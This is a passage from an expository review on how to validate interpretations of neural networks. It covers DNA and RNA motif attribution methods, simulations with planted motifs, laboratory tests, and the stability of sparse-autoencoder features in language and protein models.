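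Suppose a filter detects CAC and is active at two positions. At one of them, CAC is part of a complete CACGTG motif, and at the other it is a stray fragment that the network ignores. If we leave out all other positions and filters, the two methods give:

| | CAC in a complete motif | Stray CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 1.2 | 0 |
| GradCAM (weight 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

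GradCAM can't distinguish the motif from the fragment, because averaging has removed the information about context.

Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported good results for the GradCAM-based method on a simpler simulation, whose positives contained the TAL1 motif. The motif's core, CAGATG, is only six letters long. A single first-layer filter in their DeepSEA-like network could probably detect all of it, so the surrounding letters didn't matter.

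On the more realistic data, GradCAM did poorly, especially for the DeepSEA-like network, whose first-layer filters are 8 letters wide. Gradient times activation far outperformed it there at the same layer. GradCAM did less badly on the Basset-like network, whose 19-letter filters can hold more complete motifs. GradCAM implicitly relies on a filter meaning the same thing wherever it is active, which isn't the case when filters hold fragments of motifs.

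Another method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients along a straight path from a reference sequence to the real one. It sometimes did worse than using the gradient at the real sequence alone. Prakash and colleagues suspect the path is the cause, because it passes through inputs the network never saw in training, such as a position that is half A and half T. They found that the network's output could move away from its final value along the path.

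The DeepSEA-like network had the best attribution scores and also predicted better. Its short first-layer filters would probably give it a low motif-recovery score, so a researcher who used that score to choose a network to interpret could have picked the wrong one.

With this pipeline, Prakash and colleagues know where the motifs are, but not which motifs or combinations determine the labels, because the labels come from real cells. This makes the test more realistic but leaves the rule unknown. Another compromise is to mask, move or change particular sites in real sequences, which *inMOTIFin* (2025), a program for simulating regulatory DNA, supports. This keeps the natural background, including any unknown motifs.

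### Known answers outside biology

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely, while it ran three video games. When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found some that only one of the games needed. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because a transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game.

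The other methods also produced plausible results that did little to explain how the chip processes information. Nobody could have checked this with a brain. Similarly, a neuron that responds to a CTCF site may look dedicated to CTCF while doing something more general.

Researchers have also built artificial data for testing SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly, without training a language model:

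activations = Σᵢ *c*(*i*) · *d*(*i*) + *b*

Each true feature *i* has a direction *d*(*i*) and a strength *c*(*i*), which is zero when the feature is inactive, and *b* is a constant. In the standard version, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Some features tend to be active together, and many form hierarchies. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only when a feature for dogs is.

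Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of SAE on 200 million examples each, then compared every SAE feature with its closest true feature. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. The SAEs also had only 4,096 features, which makes them more likely to mix several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for real language models are always too small as well.

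The most surprising result was that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type, but their features matched the true ones poorly. These SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution from the activations before looking for the feature that best fits what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. The other SAEs then reconstructed the activations less well, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even though the features they learned were further from the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

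Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, including in protein models. Simon and Zou's SAEs preserved most of ESM-2's predictive accuracy, but another set of features might have preserved it equally well.

### When the network learns something else

When we plant motifs, we know what the data contain but not how the network stores them. In Koo and Eddy's experiment, this varied with the network's design. An interpretation that disagrees with the planted answer may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a network that solved the task in another way.

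Prakash and colleagues met this problem when they tested in-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and measures the effect on the output. It did slightly worse than DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference sequence. One possible reason is that changing a single letter may not be enough to disrupt a motif. They also suggest that some of the motifs may not matter in their context, in which case the test would be counting correct low scores as errors.

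One remedy is to confirm that the network relies on the planted signal before testing any explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added misleading signals to training data and verified that their models relied on them. They tested three types of explanation, including attribution, and found them ineffective at revealing a signal that the user didn't already know about. The failure lies with the explanations, because the models did use the signal.

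InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers whose internal workings are also specified in advance. Each is trained to carry out a known algorithm, with the steps assigned to particular parts of the network. Training copies one part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the algorithm. It also adjusts the remaining parts so that they have no effect on the output. A method for finding circuits should then identify the parts that carry out the algorithm and leave out the others.

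### Whether known answers can guard real research

Failure in a simulation is usually more informative than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this argument for their benchmark, where every feature is a straight direction, as the design of SAEs presupposes. If an SAE can't find the features there, it is unlikely to find them in a real language model, where they may be more complicated. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the artificial data could be harder in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much those features overlap.

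They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns researchers had already seen in real language models, such as SAEs performing worse than probes. This is reassuring, but the evidence would be stronger if the benchmark had predicted a pattern before anyone observed it.

Researchers disagree about how much protection such tests can offer. In most of machine learning, researchers can use public benchmarks to find bad ideas quickly, but interpretability has no equivalent score for whether someone has understood a network. One of InterpBench's creators has argued that models with known answers could help fill this gap, because researchers would only have to build a realistic enough test model instead of ruling out every possible source of doubt about a method.

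A more sceptical researcher agreed that this work was valuable but argued that a model trained realistically may not learn the algorithm we expect. Forcing it to learn a particular algorithm avoids this problem, but then the algorithm or the training may not resemble what happens in real networks. Researchers therefore can't assume that raising their score on InterpBench means their methods are improving.

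The GradCAM result supports the sceptic, because GradCAM had passed a known-answer test that was too easy to reveal the method's flaw. But exposing that flaw took another simulation, because with real DNA alone it would have been unclear whether GradCAM had missed the motifs or the network had never used them.

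## Tests by intervention and by prediction

Suppose a network trained on real DNA has a filter that matches the CTCF motif. The match supports the claim that the network contains the motif, but not that the network uses it to make predictions or that living cells use it. To show that the network uses it, we have to change the network or its input and see whether the predictions change. To show that cells use it, we have to change the DNA in a cell or make an equally direct measurement.

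A network can contain a motif without using it, as with the ExplaiNN units that matched CTCF but had almost no effect on the CTCF predictions. A network can also use a pattern that has no function in cells, if the experimental method produced the pattern.

### Switching off filters

Filter nullification tests whether a network depends on a filter. Pei and colleagues ran their network on a test set, then replaced one filter's activation at every position with that filter's average over the test set, ran the network again, and measured how much each prediction changed. Later layers then receive the same number from the filter whatever the sequence contains. Using the average instead of zero keeps the input to the next layer at its usual level, so the change in predictions mostly reflects lost information.

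Their network makes thousands of predictions for each sequence, so they summarised the changes in one number:

influence(*k*) = Σₜ (change in prediction *t* when filter *k* is off)²

A filter's influence doesn't show how its effect is spread across predictions. A filter that changes one prediction by 0.3 has an influence of 0.09, and so does a filter that changes nine predictions by 0.1. The first could be specific to one cell type, while the second could detect something that all cells share.

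The ExplaiNN paper uses nullification to check its network against DanQ. Seven of DanQ's filters matched motifs of the FOX family of transcription factors, and each was switched off in turn. The effects agreed with ExplaiNN, where a FOX unit was important for predicting the binding of FOXA1 and of AR, the androgen receptor. This makes biological sense because FOXA1 helps shape AR activity in prostate cells.

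However, switching off one of seven similar filters leaves the other six in place. Suppose two filters both detect the same motif, each has an activation of 6 when the motif is present, and the network predicts binding with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* − 4))

where *a* and *b* are the two activations. If the motif is rare, each filter's average activation is close to 0, so switching a filter off sets its activation to about 0.

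| Filters switched off | *a* + *b* − 4 | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.00 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | −4 | 0.02 |

Testing the filters one at a time would suggest that each contributes only 0.12, although the prediction depends almost entirely on the motif they share.

Researchers can reduce this problem by switching off together all the filters that match a motif. But they may miss a filter that holds only part of the motif, and a filter for a fragment such as CAC may contribute to several motifs. Nullification therefore tests whether a filter matters. It tests whether a motif matters only if the filter holds the whole motif and no other filter does. Changing the motif in the input is usually simpler.

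### Changing letters in the input

In-silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time, trying all three alternatives at every position, so a 200-letter sequence has 600 variants. The method works regardless of how the network stores its motifs, because it uses only the input and the output.

Mutagenesis can also reveal sites that a search for the motif would miss. In *Global importance analysis*, Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) studied ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind to short pieces of RNA. The protein RBFOX1 binds to UGCAUG (RNA has the letter U where DNA has T). In one sequence with a high predicted score, mutagenesis highlighted a perfect copy of this motif. Another sequence had a high score because it contained several weak sites, although its best copy of the motif had two mismatches.

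Many attribution methods work backwards from the output through the network, so they don't need to run it on every variant. DeepSHAP, for example, gives each letter a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for the sequence and the prediction for reference sequences.

These scores can be unreliable even when the network predicts well. Nagai and colleagues explain that training rewards accurate predictions but not smooth ones, so the gradient at a particular sequence may reflect small irregularities in what the network has learned. A gradient also measures, for example, the effect of adding a little A at a position that already has a C. Real DNA has exactly one letter at each position, so part of the gradient describes changes that can't happen and appears as noise.

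Redundancy is a problem here too, because mutating one of two copies of a motif has little effect if either copy is enough for a high prediction. Mutagenesis and attribution also describe one sequence at a time, so it is hard to tell from a few examples how much a motif matters in general.

### Inserting a motif into many backgrounds

Global importance analysis estimates a motif's average effect by inserting it into many sequences:

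importance(*m*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ [ *f*(*x*ₙ with *m*) − *f*(*x*ₙ) ]

Here *x*ₙ is the *n*th background sequence, *f* is the network's prediction, and *N* is the number of backgrounds. An invented example with four backgrounds shows the calculation.

| Background | Prediction without the motif | Prediction with the motif | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
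| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The motif's global importance is 0.35. Without the comparison, a reader might conclude from background 4 that the motif contributes 0.90, although half of that comes from something else in the sequence. The average also hides the motif's small effect in background 3, so the individual differences are worth looking at.

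We can test for interactions in the same way. If a second motif raises the average prediction by 0.10 on its own and the two together raise it by 0.65, their combined effect is 0.20 larger than the sum of their separate effects.

According to Nagai and colleagues, removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, and inserting it into random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. A motif that works only beside a partner would seem important when we remove it from real DNA but unimportant when we insert it alone into random DNA.

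Koo and colleagues inserted RBFOX1 sites into 1,000 background sequences of 41 letters each. They found that the effects of several sites largely add up in ResidualBind, though less so when two sites are so close that the proteins binding them would obstruct each other. They also inserted every possible short string without consulting a database, and the six-letter string with the largest effect was UGCAUG, the known motif. When they changed its letters one at a time, the predicted effects correlated with laboratory measurements of how strongly RBFOX1 binds to the same variants (p = 0.0015), so the network had learned something true about the protein's binding, at least in a test tube.

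RNA can fold back on itself into a hairpin, with a paired stem and an open loop at the end. Another protein, VTS1, binds more strongly when its motif is in the loop. Sequences with low binding scores also contained the motif, but in the stem. Koo and colleagues inserted the motif into the stems and loops of artificial hairpins, and the network predicted stronger binding when it was in the loop, even though the network's only input was the RNA sequence. A motif-recovery score would be the same whether or not the network had learned this rule.

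This may explain why ResidualBind predicts so well. Its motifs resemble those found by simpler methods, but its predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with measured binding, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for two methods based on PWMs. Koo and colleagues think the improvement comes from spacing, position and context.

They also found that in nearly all of the 244 experiments, GC-rich sequence near one end of the RNA raised the predicted binding. They don't know why, but several steps of the laboratory procedure could cause this pattern, so it may have nothing to do with the proteins. Because the network uses the pattern, the pattern would still pass any test that only measures changes in the predictions.

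The result of an insertion test can also depend on the backgrounds. Koo and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing them, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with weak or strong binding, and found similar results where they checked. But the experiments used RNA designed to be diverse, so random backgrounds resembled the training data. Random DNA may be unlike the genomic DNA that most networks learn from. Nagai and colleagues warn that if a network generalises poorly to altered sequences, its responses can be misleading even though the method measures them correctly.

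### Combining attribution scores into motifs

Global importance analysis needs a candidate motif to insert. Researchers often find candidates with TF-MoDISco, a program described in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018). The program takes attribution scores for many sequences and cuts out short, high-scoring stretches called seqlets. It groups similar seqlets, aligns those in each group and averages them into a motif.

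TF-MoDISco doesn't require any single unit to hold the motif. If a later layer assembles CACGTG from fragments and the motif raises the prediction, all six letters should get high attribution scores and end up in the same seqlet. A stray CAC that doesn't affect the prediction should be left out. If the attribution scores are reliable, the output is therefore closer than a set of filter logos to a list of the motifs the network uses.

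The benefit depends on how the network stores its motifs. The ExplaiNN paper found that TF-MoDISco recovered 20 types of motif from DanQ, only one more than DanQ's filters did. DanQ pools heavily, which probably means that many of its filters already hold whole motifs. We expect a larger gain in networks whose filters hold fragments.

Researchers still usually name the resulting motifs by comparing them with JASPAR, so a motif that nobody has catalogued remains hard to recognise. This can affect evaluations. For its real datasets, *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* collected the best database matches from all the methods it compared, kept those with support in the literature as the relevant motifs, and counted every other discovered motif as extraneous. A method that found a real but unknown motif would have lost credit for it.

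*TSPTFBS 2.0*, a 2023 paper on plant transcription factors, tested whether its network uses the core motifs that TF-MoDISco found. For each motif, it inserted the best-matching sequence at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the protein doesn't bind. The average change in the predicted probability of binding shows whether the motif is sufficient to change the network's prediction, even if it matches no known motif.

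The motifs a network uses also depend on what it predicts. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) trained one network to predict protein binding and another to predict open DNA in the same mouse stem cells. The first found the motifs of all five factors under study, and the second found all but Nanog's. Nanog seems to bind mainly where other proteins have already opened the DNA, so its motif may be of little use for predicting open DNA. A relevant-match score would still count the missing motif as a failure if the list included all five factors.

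### Whole attribution maps and SEAM

Cutting attribution maps into seqlets loses the arrangement of motifs along a sequence. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAM, a method that keeps the maps whole. SEAM usually makes 100,000 variants of one stretch of DNA by changing about 10% of the letters at random, calculates an attribution map for each variant, and groups variants with similar maps.

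SEAM then checks how much each position varies within a group. At a position that doesn't affect the grouping, about 90% of the variants keep the original letter and the rest are split among the other three, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits:

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 3 · (0.033 · log₂ 0.033) ≈ 0.63

If the group depends on an intact motif, its variants nearly all have the same letters there, and the entropy is close to 0. If the group consists of variants that have lost the motif, the entropy is above 0.63, because many different mutations can destroy it.

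In one fruit-fly sequence, a single mutation turned an AP-1 motif into a binding site for TTK, a protein that represses genes, and the predicted activity fell sharply. Two other mutations removed the AP-1 motif but created a new one three letters away, and the predicted activity stayed about the same. Mutating one letter at a time would have shown that the original site matters but could have missed the replacement motif, which needed both mutations.

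SEAM also separates motifs from a diffuse background signal that changes little when individual letters mutate. At the promoter of one human gene, *PPIF*, this background followed GC content, and subtracting it left sharper motifs that closely matched JASPAR entries. Seitz and colleagues think the background is biological, partly because networks trained on two different experiments that measure open DNA gave similar backgrounds, which makes an error specific to one experiment less likely. But this evidence comes from networks, so we would need to alter the background in real DNA to find out whether cells respond to it.

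### Where a motif has its effect

Some networks predict a profile, with a value for every position in the DNA. BPNet, which Avsec, Weilert and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts transcription factor binding in this way. Attribution methods need a single output number, so researchers often sum the profile, which can hide a motif's effect. For example, if a motif lowers the signal at its centre by 4 and raises it by 2 on each side, its total effect is zero.

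McAnany, Weilert and colleagues solve this problem with PISA (*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, 2026). PISA calculates a separate attribution score for each pair of an input letter and an output position, so a region of 1,000 letters with 1,000 outputs gets a million scores.

In a network that predicts open DNA in fruit-fly embryos, PISA revealed a repeat of the letters CA that makes the DNA less open over about 50 letters and slightly more open on either side. At one well-studied site, the repeat didn't show up in the ordinary attribution scores because the two effects cancelled out. At some other sites they didn't cancel completely, so TF-MoDISco could find the repeat. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 copies with random letters in the network's input, the predicted dip flattened but the total barely changed.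 Someone who measured only the total would have concluded that the network doesn't use the repeat.

PISA also exposed patterns caused by the experimental method. To locate nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, biologists cut DNA with an enzyme called MNase and sequence the fragments that the nucleosomes protect. MNase prefers to cut at certain sequences, and a network trained on yeast data learned these preferences along with the real signal. TF-MoDISco found many motifs that reflected only the enzyme's cutting preferences.

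A letter that shifts a nucleosome should affect both ends of a fragment, while a letter that attracts the enzyme affects only the end where it cuts. McAnany and colleagues therefore aligned the scores for the two ends and subtracted one from the other, which cancelled the nucleosome signal and left the enzyme's preferences. They used these preferences to train a corrected network. The motifs it learned included runs of A and the motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, two proteins already known to position nucleosomes.

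The original network did use the enzyme's motifs, so nullification or mutagenesis would have confirmed them. Identifying them as artefacts required knowing how the experiment works. The runs of A, by contrast, appear to influence nucleosomes, but no known yeast transcription factor binds them, so a database of binding motifs may have no suitable entry.

### Explanations of DNABERT-2

DNABERT-2 is a transformer trained on the genomes of many species. It reads DNA in tokens, chunks that usually contain several letters. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) adapted the attribution method AttnLRP to the model and compared the results with those for ordinary convolutional networks. The two tasks were to distinguish human promoters from random coding DNA, and fruit-fly enhancers, which increase gene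 activity, from random stretches of the genome.

They tested whether the explanations were faithful to the network by altering the highest-scoring tokens, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and measuring the change in the prediction. As a check, they did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. For real promoters and enhancers, altering high-scoring tokens generally changed DNABERT-2's predictions at least as much as equivalent alterations changed those of the convolutional networks. Altering up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring, had little effect. This is good evidence that the scores identify parts of the sequence that DNABERT-2 uses, although one network may simply be more sensitive to damaged input than another.

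The DNA scores are also only part of the explanation. The largest scores went to two special tokens that DNABERT-2 adds at the start and end of every sequence. Kurth and colleagues removed these scores and rescaled the rest, because the special tokens don't correspond to any particular DNA. This makes patterns in the DNA visible, but it leaves out tokens through which much of the information may reach the prediction.

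Kurth and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on the scores and compared the resulting patterns with JASPAR. Every pattern from DNABERT-2 matched a known motif, which is a perfect any-match score, but they note that the patterns could still be spurious. For promoters, the patterns were mostly GC boxes, which are stretches rich in G and C. The promoters in the dataset have an average GC content of 62%, compared with 48% for the other sequences. A network that measured only composition could use this difference to identify promoters. It would give high scores to GC-rich stretches, and the resulting patterns would probably match GC-rich motifs.

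Their faithfulness test can't settle this, because altering GC-rich tokens would lower the prediction in either case. We might settle it by inserting a GC box into many backgrounds, then inserting a scrambled version with the same letters. If both raised the prediction equally, DNABERT-2 would be responding to composition rather than to the motif.

Kurth and colleagues are more confident about the fruit-fly data. They argue that known repressive motifs in sequences without enhancers confirm that the networks use plausible biology and not artefacts. A database match is not enough to show this, since a plausible motif may merely accompany whatever the network relies on.

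### Predictions tested in the laboratory

BPNet is the best-known network whose learned rule biologists have tested by editing a genome. Avsec and colleagues trained it on the binding of Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four proteins that help keep mouse stem cells unspecialised. Its predictions suggested that one protein's motif often helps another protein bind, but not the reverse. For example, the Oct4-Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but Nanog's motif does little for Oct4. This is a demanding prediction, because mutating the Oct4-Sox2 motif should affect the binding of both Oct4 and Nanog, while mutating Nanog's motif should affect only Nanog's. Avsec and colleagues confirmed it by using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change individual letters in the cells' DNA.

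A database of single motifs contains no such rule, so the experiment tested a rule that came only from the network. The same is true of *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025), which used BPNet to study TEAD4 and its partner YAP1 in mouse cells that help form the placenta. The network revealed pairs of TEAD4 motifs with a strict spacing, and the resulting rules predicted how small changes to the DNA would alter enhancer activity. The study also shows why a motif's name can mislead. YAP1 attaches to DNA through TEAD4, so the motif that predicts where YAP1 binds is TEAD4's.

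McAnany and colleagues tested designed sequences in yeast. In the *PHO5* promoter, a nucleosome normally covers a strong binding site for the protein Pho4. They used a search program to look for at most three mutations that would expose the site, and evaluated each attempt with their corrected network. In the design they chose, two mutations created an Abf1 motif about 20 letters from the Pho4 site, and the third had little predicted effect. They made the three changes in living yeast, and the nucleosome moved off the site as predicted.

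They also tested two other designs. One shifted the nucleosome as predicted, but for the other, the network wrongly predicted where a stable nucleosome would be. Two successes out of three are encouraging for such specific predictions, but three designs are too few to estimate how often the network is right.

The successful design is good evidence that a new Abf1 motif can move a nucleosome in yeast. It is weaker evidence that the network was needed to discover this, since biologists already knew that Abf1 affects nucleosomes. The network added a specific place to put the motif and a prediction of where the nucleosome would go.

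In a much larger experiment, researchers at Berkeley Lab and Stanford University took seven human enhancers that are active in the developing brain, heart, limbs or face, divided them into blocks of 12 letters, and mutated every block at least once. They tested over 260 altered enhancers in more than 1,700 transgenic mice. Mutating a block changed the enhancer's activity in 69% of cases, with a loss in 60% and a gain in 9%. Machine-learning models had marked motifs in the enhancers, and 88% of these coincided with changes in activity.

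The models did better than chance, but by much less than the 88% figure suggests, because so many blocks matter that a motif placed at random would coincide with a change about 69% of the time. That chance is even higher if a motif that spans two blocks counts when either of them matters. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the important blocks had no predicted motif.

The gains in activity are a harder test for a network. In one case, changes to an enhancer that normally works in the face and limbs made it active in the heart. A network trained only on data from the face or limbs could identify every motif the enhancer needs there and still fail to predict the heart activity.

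## Tests of agreement, controls and structure without a reference list

When a filter matches nothing in JASPAR, the database can't show whether the filter has learned noise, part of a motif or a new motif. Experiments in living cells could settle this, but they are too slow to run on every candidate. Researchers therefore also use tests that need no list of correct motifs. They can retrain the network to see whether the same pattern reappears, or compare the network with an untrained one. These tests quickly rule out some worthless interpretations, but an artefact can still pass them.

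### Agreement between retrained networks

Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can learn different filters. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* dealt with this by combining 1,000 networks of ten designs. It found 373 motifs that matched a filter in more than 50 networks. FOXA1's motif matched a filter in 838 networks and CTCF's in 833. The networks predicted 30 measurements, including where six transcription factors bind, and the motifs of all six were among the 373.

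An average network had 29 filters that matched a known motif. At the study's false discovery rate of 5%, one or two of these matches would be spurious, or about 1,450 across 1,000 networks. If these were spread evenly over a database of 1,000 motifs, each motif would get one or two, far below the cutoff of 50. But some motifs are easier to match by accident than others. A motif with a 10% chance of a spurious match in each network would match in about 100 networks and pass the cutoff.

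Matsubara, Machida and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *QTFPred*, which describes a network that predicts transcription factor binding and simulates a small quantum circuit in its first layer. They trained each network five times and counted a motif as detected only if it matched in at least four runs. If the runs were independent, a motif with a 10% chance of matching in each run would pass this test about once in 2,000 tries.

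Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret. CTCF's motif matched no filter in 167 of the islet networks, although they were trained to predict CTCF binding, among other things. Those networks may well have stored the motif in fragments, especially since networks with shorter filters had fewer matches. So two networks can have learned the same motif even if only one has a filter for it.

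Agreement could be most useful for patterns that aren't in the database. Of the 320 first-layer filters in an islet network, an average of 177 responded differently to different sequences, but only 29 matched a known motif. The study suggests that some of the others detect new motifs. An unmatched pattern that appeared in hundreds of networks would be unlikely to be noise, but it could still be a fragment. The 373 motifs don't help with unmatched patterns, because they include only patterns that had already matched the database.

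Retraining changes a network's starting weights but not its data. A network trained on MNase data can learn the enzyme's cutting preferences. A thousand others trained on the same data could learn them too, and their agreement would make the artefact look more convincing.

To rule out an artefact, we need agreement between different sources of data. Matsubara and colleagues found that in places where the protein MAX binds, the motifs of MAX and E2F6 tend to be 36 or 99 letters apart, and they saw the same two distances in data from a different laboratory. However, both laboratories studied MAX in the same type of cell and probably found many of the same binding sites, where the motifs are necessarily the same distance apart. The agreement therefore only makes an error in the list of sites less likely. It doesn't show that the spacing helps the proteins to bind.

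### Choosing a network to interpret

Zhang (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks on Genetic Motif Discovery*, asks how well interpreting a network recovers the true motifs when only its predictive accuracy is known. Zhang calls this motif identifiability and measures it by how similar the learned motifs are to the true ones. In controlled experiments, more accurate networks tended to recover the motifs better, but similarity varied widely even among accurate networks. Using 128 filters when 16 were enough could make recovery worse without reducing accuracy.

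If accuracy doesn't identify the best network to interpret, we need another criterion. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, propose checking whether a network's attribution scores highlight the same patterns in many sequences, since real motifs should recur across sequences and noise should not. This check compares sequences within one network, so it requires no retraining.

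One of their two methods takes the letters with the top 10% of attribution scores in each sequence, adds two letters after each highlighted stretch, and counts the six-letter words in the result. It then compares these counts with the counts for the whole sequences:

consistency = Σ_w *p*(*w*) · log [ *p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*) ]

Here *p*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the highlighted stretches and *q*(*w*) is its share overall. If all 4,096 possible words are equally common overall and we use base-2 logarithms, the consistency ranges from 0, when the highlighted stretches contain all words equally often, to log₂ 4,096 = 12, when they contain only one word.

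Majdandzic and colleagues tested the measure on artificial DNA with planted motifs. They trained 390 networks and kept the 327 with an AUC of at least 0.97. For each one, they divided the average attribution score on the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio didn't correlate with accuracy, but it generally rose with consistency. The result is compatible with Zhang's finding that accurate networks tend to recover motifs better, because the 327 networks varied little in accuracy.

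Majdandzic and colleagues then applied the measure to 26 networks that predict open DNA in human cells. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent attribution scores. Among networks with similar accuracy, known motifs were easier to see in the more consistent scores, although the researchers judged this by eye.

They acknowledge that the measure also favours networks that have learned less. In the example with 4,096 equally common words, a network that highlights four words equally often has a consistency of 10, while a network that highlights only one has a consistency of 12. A researcher who wants a full list of motifs could therefore pick the wrong network. A pattern that the laboratory method introduces into every sequence would also count as consistent.

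### Agreement between sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE on a trained network's activations introduces the same problem again. Researchers can keep the network fixed, train two SAEs from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights), and compare their features.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a typical way to compare two SAEs. The first step is to calculate the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one SAE and every direction in the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm then pairs the features one to one to maximize their total similarity. A feature counts as shared if its encoder and decoder directions lead to the same pairing and both have a similarity above 0.7.

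In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

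The share depends strongly on the number of features, as figures from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) show.

| Features in each SAE | Features with a match in the other SAE | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls as the SAE grows, but their number rises. Koo and Eddy saw the same trade-off when they gave their networks more filters. The largest SAEs also had twice as many features active at a time, so size may not be the only cause.

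Features that don't reappear in a new SAE may still reflect structure in the activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text. But groups of unstable features often covered the same part of the activations in different SAEs, even though the individual directions differed.

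An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has three features in directions *a*, *b* and *c*, all at right angles and of length 1. Another SAE has features in these directions:

(2*a* + 2*b* − *c*)/3, (−*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*)/3, (2*a* − *b* + 2*c*)/3

These also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The highest cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is below the cutoff of 0.7, so agreement on individual features would be 0%. Agreement on the three-dimensional space would still be perfect, because each SAE can build any activation that the other can (if we allow negative amounts).

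*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve equations from physics. Paired features from SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were gave stable results across networks trained from different seeds.

*Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, a preprint by Steenwyk, reports much higher agreement for protein models. It found that 78% of features converged between ESM-2, which learned from amino acid sequences alone, and the larger ESM-3, which also takes in other information about proteins. When Steenwyk shuffled the data to estimate chance agreement, the figure was 14.2%. The gap is good evidence that the models have something in common. We can't conclude that protein features are more stable than Llama's, because the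 criteria for a match may differ. Both protein models also learned from natural proteins, so they could share any bias in the protein databases.

### Comparing with untrained networks

A different test is to apply the same interpretation method to a network with random weights. If the results look just as good, they can't be evidence of what the network learned in training.

Matsubara and colleagues ran this control on QTFPred's 64 first-layer filters. For the factor JUND, the matrices from trained filters had an average information content of 5.68 bits, compared with 3.58 bits for random filters. A random filter still produces a pattern because its weights favour some letters by chance, and the stretches of DNA that activate it most share those letters. A researcher who saw only the random filters' logos might think the filters had learned something.

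The difference between 5.68 and 3.58 bits was highly significant, and two other factors gave similar results. Random filters also had no significant match in JASPAR, while trained ones closely matched the expected motifs. The patterns therefore came from training, but this doesn't show that QTFPred relies on them or that they are biological, since a filter that has learned an artefact would also differ from a random one.

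SAEs on language models have done worse on this control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature, a test called fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models.

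The test was still somewhat informative. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent meaning, and the scores fell almost to chance.

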